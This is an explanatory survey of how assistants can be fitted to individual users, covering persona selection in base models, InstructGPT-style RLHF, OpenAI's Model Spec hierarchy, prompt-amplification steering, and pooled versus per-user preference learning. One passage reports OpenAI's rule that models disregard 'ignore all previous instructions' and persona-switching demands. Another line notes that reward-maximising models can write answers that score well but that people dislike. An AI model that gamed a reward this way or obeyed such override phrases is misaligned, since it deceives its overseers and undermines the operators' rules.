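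In a more informative experiment of their own, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's text, so the Assistant was not the speaker. In one example, it made the coin land on the preferred task 88% of the time and on the other 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically stayed close to even odds. Fine-tuning had evidently changed more than who speaks in the Assistant's turn. A user who asks such a model to write as somebody else may get text that still shows some of the Assistant's traits.

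Marks and colleagues are unsure how much the theory covers. It allows for fine-tuning to teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools. They cite mixed evidence on whether fine-tuning mostly draws out existing abilities. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch. They consider the strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the model learned in pretraining, somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also expect more fine-tuning to leave more room for behaviour that no persona explains, although they had not found the theory any less useful in 2025, when the amount of fine-tuning grew substantially.

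### Selecting a particular person

The Assistant is only one of the characters a user might want. Kang and colleagues, who regard base models as mixtures of people, argue that a short sample of someone's dialogue can get a base model to imitate that person. They think, with good reason, that this works better than listing the person's traits.

Samples of a user's writing can give a model more evidence about her than a description can. Suppose one writer in a thousand fits the description "a nurse in Leeds who rents and hates confrontation". The description then raises the odds on the nurse, compared with a random writer, by a factor of 1,000. If she instead supplies a message of 50 tokens, each on average 1.2 times as probable from her as from other writers, the message would raise the odds by a factor of about 9,100 if the tokens were independent. The true figure would be lower, because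 tokens in real text reveal some of the same information, and Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence in a prompt grows less than proportionally. But each further message adds evidence, while most people run out of traits to list.

A sample is also more direct than a label. A model can use the word "nurse" only if it has learned how people who call themselves nurses write, from text that contains both the label and the style. A sample shows the style itself, so it can convey features that nobody knows how to name, which makes it promising for the aunt's tone.

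Kang and colleagues did not run a head-to-head test of samples against trait lists. Their experiments compare base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and measure how well each predicts what a person says next. They used five collections of conversations:

- Reddit threads
- WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two sets of conversations between people and chatbots
- MultiWOZ, in which people ask for information and make bookings in Cambridge
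- DialOp, in which one person helps another to plan a trip

They took 1,024 conversations from each of the first three datasets, each ending just before a person's next message. MultiWOZ supplied 807 such points and DialOp 306. Each model then wrote eight versions of the next message. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The base models received only the conversation, while the tuned models were also told to continue as the user, so the two groups differed in their prompts as well as their training.

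The first measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The "Please reply by Friday" example, with its loss of 2.00, has a perplexity of 7.4, as if the model were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens at each step. A model that has learned how people write should predict human messages about as well as its own. On Reddit, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 on human messages and 16.5 on its own. The tuned version had a perplexity of 32.2 on human messages and 2.8 on its own, so it predicted its own style very well and human writing poorly.

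The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On WildChat, the same base model scored 3.8 on human messages and 7.4 on its own, which is far from equal. The tuned Llama and Mistral models also predicted their own WildChat messages less well than people's, the opposite of what the argument implies. Still, tuning made human text less predictable for every model pair and every collection.

The other main measures are MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text match, and an estimate of how many of the eight replies differ in meaning. The table gives both for Mistral-Small-24B. The last column in each group is for a "tandem" of two models, explained below.

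| Collection | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, tuned | MAUVE, tandem | Distinct replies, base | Distinct replies, tuned | Distinct replies, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

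The base models' near-perfect MAUVE scores come from the first three collections, though the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. On MultiWOZ and DialOp, all the base models scored between 0.46 and 0.71, and both tuned Qwen2.5 models scored slightly higher than their base versions on MultiWOZ. In these two collections each speaker has an assigned goal, such as booking a table for eight at 11:45 on Sunday. Such conversations are closer to what people use assistants for than Reddit threads are, and selecting a speaker works less well on them.

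The results on diversity are more consistent. The base model's replies differed more in meaning than the fine-tuned model's in every pair and every collection. This loss of diversity may depend on how developers fine-tune, since some methods, such as Spectrum Tuning, are designed to preserve a range of answers.

When playing the user, tuned models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of their assigned preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. In one trip-planning conversation, the assistant opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human user, who was told to ask for outdoor seating because of COVID, among other things, just says they are fine, and so does the base model. The tuned model immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

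### A base model proposes and a tuned model selects

Kang and colleagues concede two weaknesses in base models. They sometimes produce replies that do not belong in the conversation at all, and over a long context they can lose track of what the simulated person intends. The proposed remedy is the tandem. A base model writes several candidate messages, and a tuned model picks one:

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \in \{u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(N)}\}} s(u, c)$$

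Here s(u, c) is the tuned model's judgement of how well candidate u fits conversation c. The tuned model must copy the candidate it chooses exactly, so it cannot rewrite the message in its own style. In one version, it first describes what the simulated person believes and wants, then judges the candidates. In another, it takes the first candidate that meets every item on a checklist.

The paper claims that tandems have the best overall accuracy and diversity, but its scores only partly support this. In the table, a tandem in which a tuned Qwen3-14B selects from Mistral's candidates does much better than the base model on MultiWOZ and about the same or slightly worse elsewhere. It also came closest to people in the order in which it informs, requests and thanks. But when Qwen3-14B-Base wrote the candidates, the tandem scored 0.40 on MultiWOZ, compared with 0.71 for that base model alone.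 The tandem's replies were also less varied than the base model's in all five collections. Much of the remaining variety came from the base model, since the number of distinct replies dropped to between 2.1 and 3.1 on the three collections tested when the tuned Qwen3-14B also wrote the candidates.

None of these scores directly measures whether a simulated person keeps an intention through a long conversation, which was one of the two problems. The closest test is DialOp, where the speaker has to keep a list of wishes in mind, and the tandem did not beat the base model on it.

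The same arrangement could help someone who wants an answer. The tenant in the earlier example got a short, direct reply 13.5% of the time. If a base model wrote eight independent replies, at least one would be short and direct about 69% of the time, compared with at most 20% from reweighting the three sources. But to pick that reply, the selecting model would have to predict from her question alone that she wanted a short one.

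### Imitating a user and serving her

Kang and colleagues built their method to simulate people, for instance to test chatbots without recruiting volunteers. They say that tuned models are about as poorly suited to this purpose as base models are to being assistants. Their results therefore cannot show whether base models give users better control.

The nurse hates confrontation, and her own draft of the letter came out mild. A base model that had read enough of her messages to imitate her perfectly would write another mild letter. She wants a writer who is firmer than she is but knows about her boiler and uses only words she would use. A sample of her writing helps with the vocabulary but doesn't show how firm the letter should be. If she has letters by someone who strikes the right tone, such as her aunt, selecting a behaviour already in the model is a good solution for her. Otherwise somebody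 has to describe the writer she needs. Marks and colleagues' theory does include a helper, the Assistant, but the developer chose that character before the nurse typed anything.

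## Second view: one trained assistant that follows instructions can serve most users

Supporters of the second view think developers should train one dependable assistant and let each user direct it in words. They accept that a developer chose the Assistant's character before the nurse typed anything, but think this matters little if the character does as she asks. Users also rely on prompts under the first view, but there they may have to set up a document in which the text they want would naturally come next, instead of just stating their request.

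Much of the case is practical. An instruction takes little effort to write, works immediately and doesn't affect other users. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the default assistant but notes that fine-tuning a model for every role would need new data and a new training run each time. The developer also doesn't need to foresee everything people will want, because it teaches the model one general skill, following instructions. The view depends on whether that skill carries over to requests the model wasn't trained on.

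### The three steps of InstructGPT

The classic test of this idea is InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues made from GPT-3 in 2022. They began with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on contractors' answers for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting answers it had not seen, but further passes still improved people's ratings of what it wrote, so even with well-chosen text, a lower prediction loss did not mean a better assistant.

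In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. It outputs a number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, and the difference between two rewards predicts which answer a contractor would prefer:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

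Here a and b are two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If a's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer the contractor chose, so it is 0.31 when that answer's reward was higher by 1 and 1.31 when it was lower by 1. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

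For the third step, the team took about 31,000 customer prompts without any human answers or rankings. The model wrote an answer to each, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model from the first step, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the first-step model.

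The reward term makes the model more likely to give answers that contractors would probably like. Because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, the model can learn to write firmly for one user and gently for another, so a single assistant can serve people with opposite wishes. But where a prompt leaves something open, the reward reflects what contractors tend to like.

The reward model only approximates the contractors' judgement, so a model trained only to maximise the reward could end up writing answers that score well but that people dislike. The penalty reduces this risk by keeping the model close to answers the starting model would plausibly have given.

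The balance between the two terms also affects how varied the model's answers are. In theory, the best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the nurse types only "make this firmer", and the starting model writes one of three kinds of letter. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Letter | Reward | Starting model | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
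|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0 | 60% | 38% | 19% | 3% |
| Formal | 2 | 30% | 52% | 72% | 92% |
| Blunt but friendly, like her aunt | 1 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 4% |

As the penalty weakens, the formal letter becomes more likely and the others less so, and with no penalty every letter would be formal. The aunt's tone becomes rarer even though contractors like it better than the polite letter. Supporters of the second view would tell the nurse to ask for "blunt but friendly", which changes x and therefore the rewards. The formula also fits the first view's account of fine-tuning as selection, since it only multiplies probabilities that the starting model already had, though a large enough reward can still make a very rare answer common.

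Training on this objective lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team greatly reduced these drops by adding a third term that rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text.

### How far the skill carried over

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of the training set, and it beat the original GPT-3. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before every request. The text they chose narrowed InstructGPT's lead but did not eliminate it.

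The model could also follow instructions for tasks that were very rare in the fine-tuning data. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise code and answer questions about it. GPT-3 could do such tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. These tests were informal, so the results are only a promising sign.

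The kind of instructions used in training mattered a great deal. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Public collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Rewriting, the category that includes the landlord letter, made up 6.6%.

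InstructGPT evidently learned more than the quirks of the contractors who trained it. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it at about the same rate as the first group. In a related experiment, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6%. Both rates are close to the 72.6% rate at which the training contractors agreed with one another.

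Still, none of these people had written the customers' prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences may have been wrong. Contractors also disagreed with each other in more than a quarter of cases, and training merged their judgements into a single score, which discarded their differences. The third view starts from this loss.

### How users direct an assistant now

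A user no longer has to repeat all her wishes in every prompt. Custom instructions let her write standing requests once, such as keeping letters under 200 words and never apologising on her behalf. With saved memory, the assistant can carry facts such as the broken boiler from one conversation to another. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that most end users have little influence over how developers design these models. They list memory features as one way for users to gain some control, and fine-tuning as a more heavyweight way.

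ChatGPT also has ready-made personalities. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a user can select a base style and tone in settings and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use. Paying subscribers can set how long some models think before answering. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of one model, GPT-5.2 Instant, more conversational. It called the change a "system prompt update", which suggests that OpenAI itself uses text to adjust the assistant's manner instead of retraining the weights.

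The nurse's request settled two of the ten choices that matter to her, and custom instructions and memory can settle several more without extra typing. They can also help a request last when ChatGPT shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model to process, since the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. But she can only give instructions that she can put into words. A warmth setting helps only someone whose complaint is about warmth, and her aunt is probably both warm and blunt.

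### Who may change what

An assistant that follows instructions needs a rule for cases where the instructions conflict. Some AI companies publish theirs. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave and who can change that behaviour. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions in five levels, with higher levels overriding lower ones. It uses "developer" to mean a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models, also known as an operator.

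| Level | Who can change the behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, during use | The model gives no help with building a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the product | A shop's assistant steers customers towards the shop's own goods |
| User | The user or the developer, by explicit instruction | The model is truthful and objective by default |
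| Guideline | The user or the developer, explicitly or through context | The model avoids swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

This is the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the levels. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17 because, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

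OpenAI expects AI to become something like basic internet infrastructure, so it sets root rules only where it considers them necessary for the whole range of people who will use AI. It gives companies broad latitude because it trusts that companies that restrict their users too much will lose customers. It places as many rules as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

The reason to trust companies is the least convincing, because it assumes users can leave. If a housing association gives its tenants a letter-writing tool and instructs the model never to exceed the length of the original, a tenant who wants two more paragraphs will not get them. OpenAI recognises that users may not know such instructions exist and that their goals may differ from those of the company that wrote them.

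The two lowest levels differ in whether changing the assistant's behaviour requires an explicit request. Context alone can change its tone, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity should change only when someone explicitly asks, so that any shift is visible. OpenAI also commits to preventing customisation and personalisation in its own consumer products from overriding anything above the guideline level, so a preset personality can make the assistant blunter but should not make it less accurate.

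The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, usually up to three months ahead, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow them. Training can lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or miss situations that only arise in real use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI has released test scenarios for the document and believes the results show broad improvement in newer models, but a developer's test of its own rules is a poor substitute for measuring whether individual users got what they asked for.

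### Roles that the default resists

The main objection is that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it bad at being anything else. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model playing a six-year-old that answers "1,538 degrees Celsius" when asked for the melting point of iron. They argue that a model often follows its trained default when a system prompt conflicts with it, and they propose a way to increase the prompt's influence.

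Their method runs the same model twice at every token, once with the wanted system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." It then exaggerates the difference:

$$p_\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{sys}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}} - z_{\text{def}})\big)$$

The z values are logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. At α = 0, the model follows the wanted prompt as usual. For example, the child prompt might give the exact temperature an 80% chance and "really hot" a 20% chance, while the default prompt gives them 99% and 1%. At α = 1, the chance of "really hot" rises to 86%, because those words are much more likely under the child prompt than under the default.

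The team tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, the system prompt told the model to play a student who is weak at maths, so a low score counts as success. In another, it restricted the model to one field, such as medicine, and the model had to refuse everything else. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Maths score as weak student, α = 0 | α = 1 | Off-topic questions refused, α = 0 | α = 1 | On-topic questions accepted, α = 0 | α = 1 |
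|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 65.5 | 76.2 | 53.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 46.5 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 51.9 | 61.3 | 90.4 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 17.9 | 60.6 | 98.9 | 72.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 50.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 | 66.0 |

The Qwen models support the objection well. With an ordinary prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 92.5% as a strong student and 91.0% as a weak one, so the role made almost no difference. Olmo, also an instruction-tuned assistant, scored 89.0% and 19.0% with the prompt alone, so training an assistant does not inevitably make it resist playing a weak student. Olmo is the most recent of the five models, which might mean that developers have become better at this, but one model is weak evidence of a trend.

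The study did not test base models, so it can't show how much of the resistance comes from fine-tuning. A low maths score also doesn't prove that the model made the mistakes a weak student would. At α = 2, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11.0% as a weak student, but its score as a strong student also fell, to 75.5%, which suggests that some of the drop was a loss of ability.

The method has a similar drawback on the off-topic test. In Dong and colleagues' main results, all five models accepted fewer legitimate questions as α rose, although the paper says they go on accepting them. Acceptance stayed high when the default prompt was replaced with a description of the fault to be suppressed, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. With this prompt and α = 3, Llama refused 62.8% of ordinary off-topic questions and accepted 96.2% of on-topic ones, but it refused only 4.8% of off-topic questions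 designed to trick it.

Writing the landlord letter does not require the model to refuse anything or fail on purpose, so other results in the study are more relevant to it. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, setting α to 1 raised strict accuracy by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points, about 3 on average. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. The default therefore seems to be a minor obstacle for requests that suit an assistant. Writing at a particular reading level was harder. When a prompt asked the models to write like someone aged 6, 12, 18 or 25, the text missed the intended level by an average of 1.7 to 3.4 school grades, depending on the model. At α = 2, it still missed by 1.4 to 2.6 grades.

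A prompt can change a model's answers more than the objection implies if it contains enough statements about the user. One benchmark in the study measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far statements about a persona shift a model's answers on topics such as politics and risk. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.60 with one statement, 0.73 with one statement and α raised to 2, and 0.85 with five statements and no amplification. The other four models also gained more from extra statements than from amplification. This supports the second view, although the user has to supply five relevant statements.

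She also needs to phrase her instructions well. The team wrote the same IFEval constraints in five ways, and one model's strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% depending on the wording. Setting α to 1 narrowed the range to 65.0% to 68.6%. The method roughly doubles the computation for each answer and requires access to the model's logits, so an ordinary chatbot user could not apply it herself.

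### What a strong default is for

Defenders of the second view can reply that defaults should be hard to override, because many people set no preferences. OpenAI describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and says they let people anticipate its behaviour without writing their own instructions. The argument is strongest for people who are in no position to adjust settings, such as those in distress, who should not have to find the right menu option before getting help. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress more accurately and point people to crisis services where appropriate.

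Some of the resistance is also deliberate. OpenAI instructs its models to disregard messages that order them to ignore all previous instructions or try to confuse them into playing a different persona. In one of its examples, a company has told a tutoring model to give a 14- or 15-year-old hints and never the full solution. If the pupil demands the full solution, the model should still give a hint. A model that took on any role the pupil asked for would not work as this kind of tutor.

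This reply supports resistance that depends on who is asking, so it doesn't excuse what Dong and colleagues found. In their tests the role came from the system prompt, where a company puts its own rules. Under OpenAI's ranking, those rules should prevail over the user's wishes. In another of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app should turn down a request for sports news. The five models in the study are not OpenAI's, but a clinic that restricts a chatbot to medicine would also want it to turn down unrelated requests. By that standard, a medical assistant that explains quantum mechanics has failed to follow an instruction, and that failure protects nobody.

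A default shared by all users also changes over time. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the style of its Instant models. The first made them more conversational and the second more measured. The next three reduced caveats, then teaser phrases, then long or heavily bulleted answers. Each change may well have been an improvement, but users who had written custom instructions to counter the old habits might have to reword them. The effect of a setting can change too. A change on 10 January accidentally reduced thinking time for users who had chosen "Extended", and OpenAI restored it on 4 February.

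Users who set no preferences still differ from one another, so the assistant has to assume something about what they want. OpenAI tells its models to presume that a user's goals resemble those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid unnecessary questions, but to ask when an unclear request warrants it. This saves time when most people want the same thing. When the nurse types "make this firmer", the assistant will probably make the choices she left open, such as whether to keep the apology and whether to use the landlord's first name, the way an average person would want.

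## Third view: each user needs a training objective of their own

Supporters of the third view think much of the mismatch comes from pooled preferences, which developers create by merging many people's judgements into one training signal without recording who made them. They want developers to train towards a different objective for each user. Ouyang and colleagues accepted this view's premise when they introduced InstructGPT, writing that nobody can align one system with everyone's preferences at once.

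Under the second view, the reward r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x is the same for every user. Under the third view, the reward also depends on the user u and becomes r(x, y, u), so two people who both type "make this firmer" can get different letters.

### What pooling loses

Suppose a model can give short, medium or long answers, and 60% of its users like short answers best, then medium, then long. The other 40% have the reverse order. A first choice scores 2, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0.

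| Answer | Score from the 60% | Score from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Long | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

A developer who has to pick one length for everybody should pick short. Its average score of 1.2 is the highest that any single length can reach, but it gives 40% of users their last choice. If each user gets the length they prefer, the average is 2.0. A better way of counting the votes can't close this gap, because it would still select a single length for everybody.

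Preference training can make the result more lopsided than the vote. In the pooled comparisons, short answers beat medium ones 60% of the time, and long ones equally often. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would give short, medium and long answers rewards of about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These small differences look like a mild preference for brevity shared by everyone, although each user in the example has a firm preference. If the starting model wrote each length a third of the time, reinforcement learning with a penalty strength β of 0.1 would then produce short answers 93% of the time and long ones 0.4% of the time.

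### Pooled training as a vote

The averages in the table are Borda counts. In this voting rule, a candidate gets a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference training ranks answers in the same way whenever there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. The identity of the person judging is one example. They define the Borda count of answer a as

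$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b)$$

where A is the set of possible answers and p(a, b) is the share of all judgements that favour a over b, with a half for an answer against itself. In the example, short scores 0.57, medium 0.50 and long 0.43. The theorem states that the learned reward for a is higher than the reward for b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. It assumes a finite set of answers, unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single solution.

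This ranking sometimes agrees with average utility, the average benefit of an answer across all users. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two agree if people's deviations from the average follow the same random distribution for every answer, and that distribution meets a mild condition. They can disagree when a few people care a great deal. In the paper's example, a chatbot that helps pupils apply to college could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this information has a value of 10 for the 20% of pupils with low incomes and −1 for the rest, who have to read something they can't use. Its average benefit is 1.2, but it loses 80% of the comparisons, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

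A better algorithm can't fully solve this. According to another of the paper's theorems, any method that turns anonymous comparisons into one definite set of scores will, for some population, rank some answers differently from average utility, even with unlimited data. A comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them.

Supporters of the second view could reply that users can ask for what they want. That works well for length, since anyone can type "in detail", but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask about it.

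Pooling also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% who like long answers pretended that medium was their favourite and short their least favourite, medium would score 1.4 and win, and they would get their second choice instead of their last. This would happen even though 60% of judgements favoured short over both medium and long. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. The paper also cites the caveat that, unlike an election with its fixed list of candidates, a language model can write a vast number of different answers, and these change during training.

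Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the reward model outputs a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. One version of the method attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the helpfulness data, 23% in the harmlessness data and 47% in the two combined, which shows that it detected the mixture of standards. A developer can then favour answers whose lowest plausible score is still good. In the length example, this would select the medium length, which nobody ranks last. The method can detect that people disagree about an answer, but it can't identify which user wants it.

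### How far the shared answer can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the highest average utility that any single shared model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces, for the worst possible population of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get on average only half the utility that the best shared model would have given them.

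They assume that each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a user picks answer a over answer b with probability

$$P_u(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(s\,(u(a) - u(b))\big)$$

Here u(a) is the user's utility for a, and s is how reliably choices follow utilities (the paper writes it as β). The analysis considers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

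$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

With several comparisons per user, the same bound holds for any method that gives little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. RLHF can do worse, with a distortion of at most D(s) squared if training doesn't limit how far the model can move from the starting model.

| s | Chance of choosing the best answer (1) over the worst (0) | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
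|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The lower limit exists because choices don't fully reflect strong preferences. With s = 5, for example, 2.5% of users might value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits about 50:50, so there is no way to tell from the data which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times that of any other answer.

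With the usual limit on how far a model may move from its starting point, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. It has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are drawn in a correlated way. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model. Its distortion is D(s) in every version of the problem, the best possible guarantee.

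These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a population and a set of comparisons constructed to produce it. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether it can occur when the compared answers come from the starting model. More importantly for the third view, distortion is measured against the best model that all users could share. In the length example, RLHF has no distortion, because it picks short and no other single length does better. The drop from 2.0 to 1.2 comes from giving everyone the same model, and Nash learning would not recover any of it. The distortion results therefore support better ways of combining users' preferences. They support separate objectives only indirectly, by showing that training may fail to reach even the best shared choice.

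### How much people differ

How much users lose by sharing one training objective depends on how far their preferences differ. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and the US. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

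In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice, compared with about 25% if participants had picked at random from the four answers on the screen. Some of the disagreement between participants reflects luck and differences in the questions. But when Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of near-identical questions, such as 14 people asking whether God exists, differences in preference remained.

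Participants agreed much more on some qualities than on others. On average, they rated the importance of a model being factual, fluent and helpful at 86 to 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and those scores were widely spread. One shared assistant may therefore do well on accuracy and fluency. PRISM probably overstates disagreement in everyday use, because the team asked people to hold some conversations about their values and some about controversial topics. It could understate disagreement about length, because the models had instructions to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so people who like long answers couldn't choose one.

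*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts, which were everyday requests such as help with writing or travel, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a default answer from Llama 3.3. For most prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus physical and economic security.

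People's scores varied widely in every country, while almost all of the 21 models answering the same prompts in English landed in the secular, self-expressive corner. The region covering the models' scores contained only 41% of people's scores. But people's scores clustered around the balanced answer, so part of this gap comes from the models' shared default being off-centre. A developer could reduce that part by moving the default toward the centre, without giving each user a separate training objective.

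The study also found a problem that separate objectives alone would not solve. People can choose only among the answers a model produces, so they can't pick a religious reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" if they never see one. Across the models, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers contained at least one expressing traditional values. When the team instead used a single prompt to ask for four answers that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60%.

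They then used each kind of data to train models towards one set of values. With ordinary samples, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, but with the more varied answers they won around 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment tests whether models can learn a preference from the data, not whether real users were happier. Still, it suggests that to learn the nurse's taste, a developer has to show her some letters that differ in the ways she cares about.

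Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Like PRISM, the dataset records who made each choice, but it has a median of 67 comparisons per person, while PRISM has 19. A personal training objective requires such records. An older public dataset, HH, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but doesn't record who made each one.

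### A reward model that takes a user vector

One way to make the reward depend on the user is to summarise her choices as a list of numbers, or vector, and give it to a shared reward model. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*.

1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and keeps each person's choices together. Names, ages and other personal details are unnecessary.
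2. A language model turns each prompt and answer into numbers. A second network, the encoder, reads several of one user's choices and outputs a probability distribution over user vectors z, which is wide if the choices reveal little.
3. The reward model receives a new answer together with a vector drawn from this distribution. It predicts the user's next choice from the difference between two rewards, as an ordinary reward model does, except that z is now an input:

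$$P(a \succ b \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,z) - r(x,b,z)\big)$$

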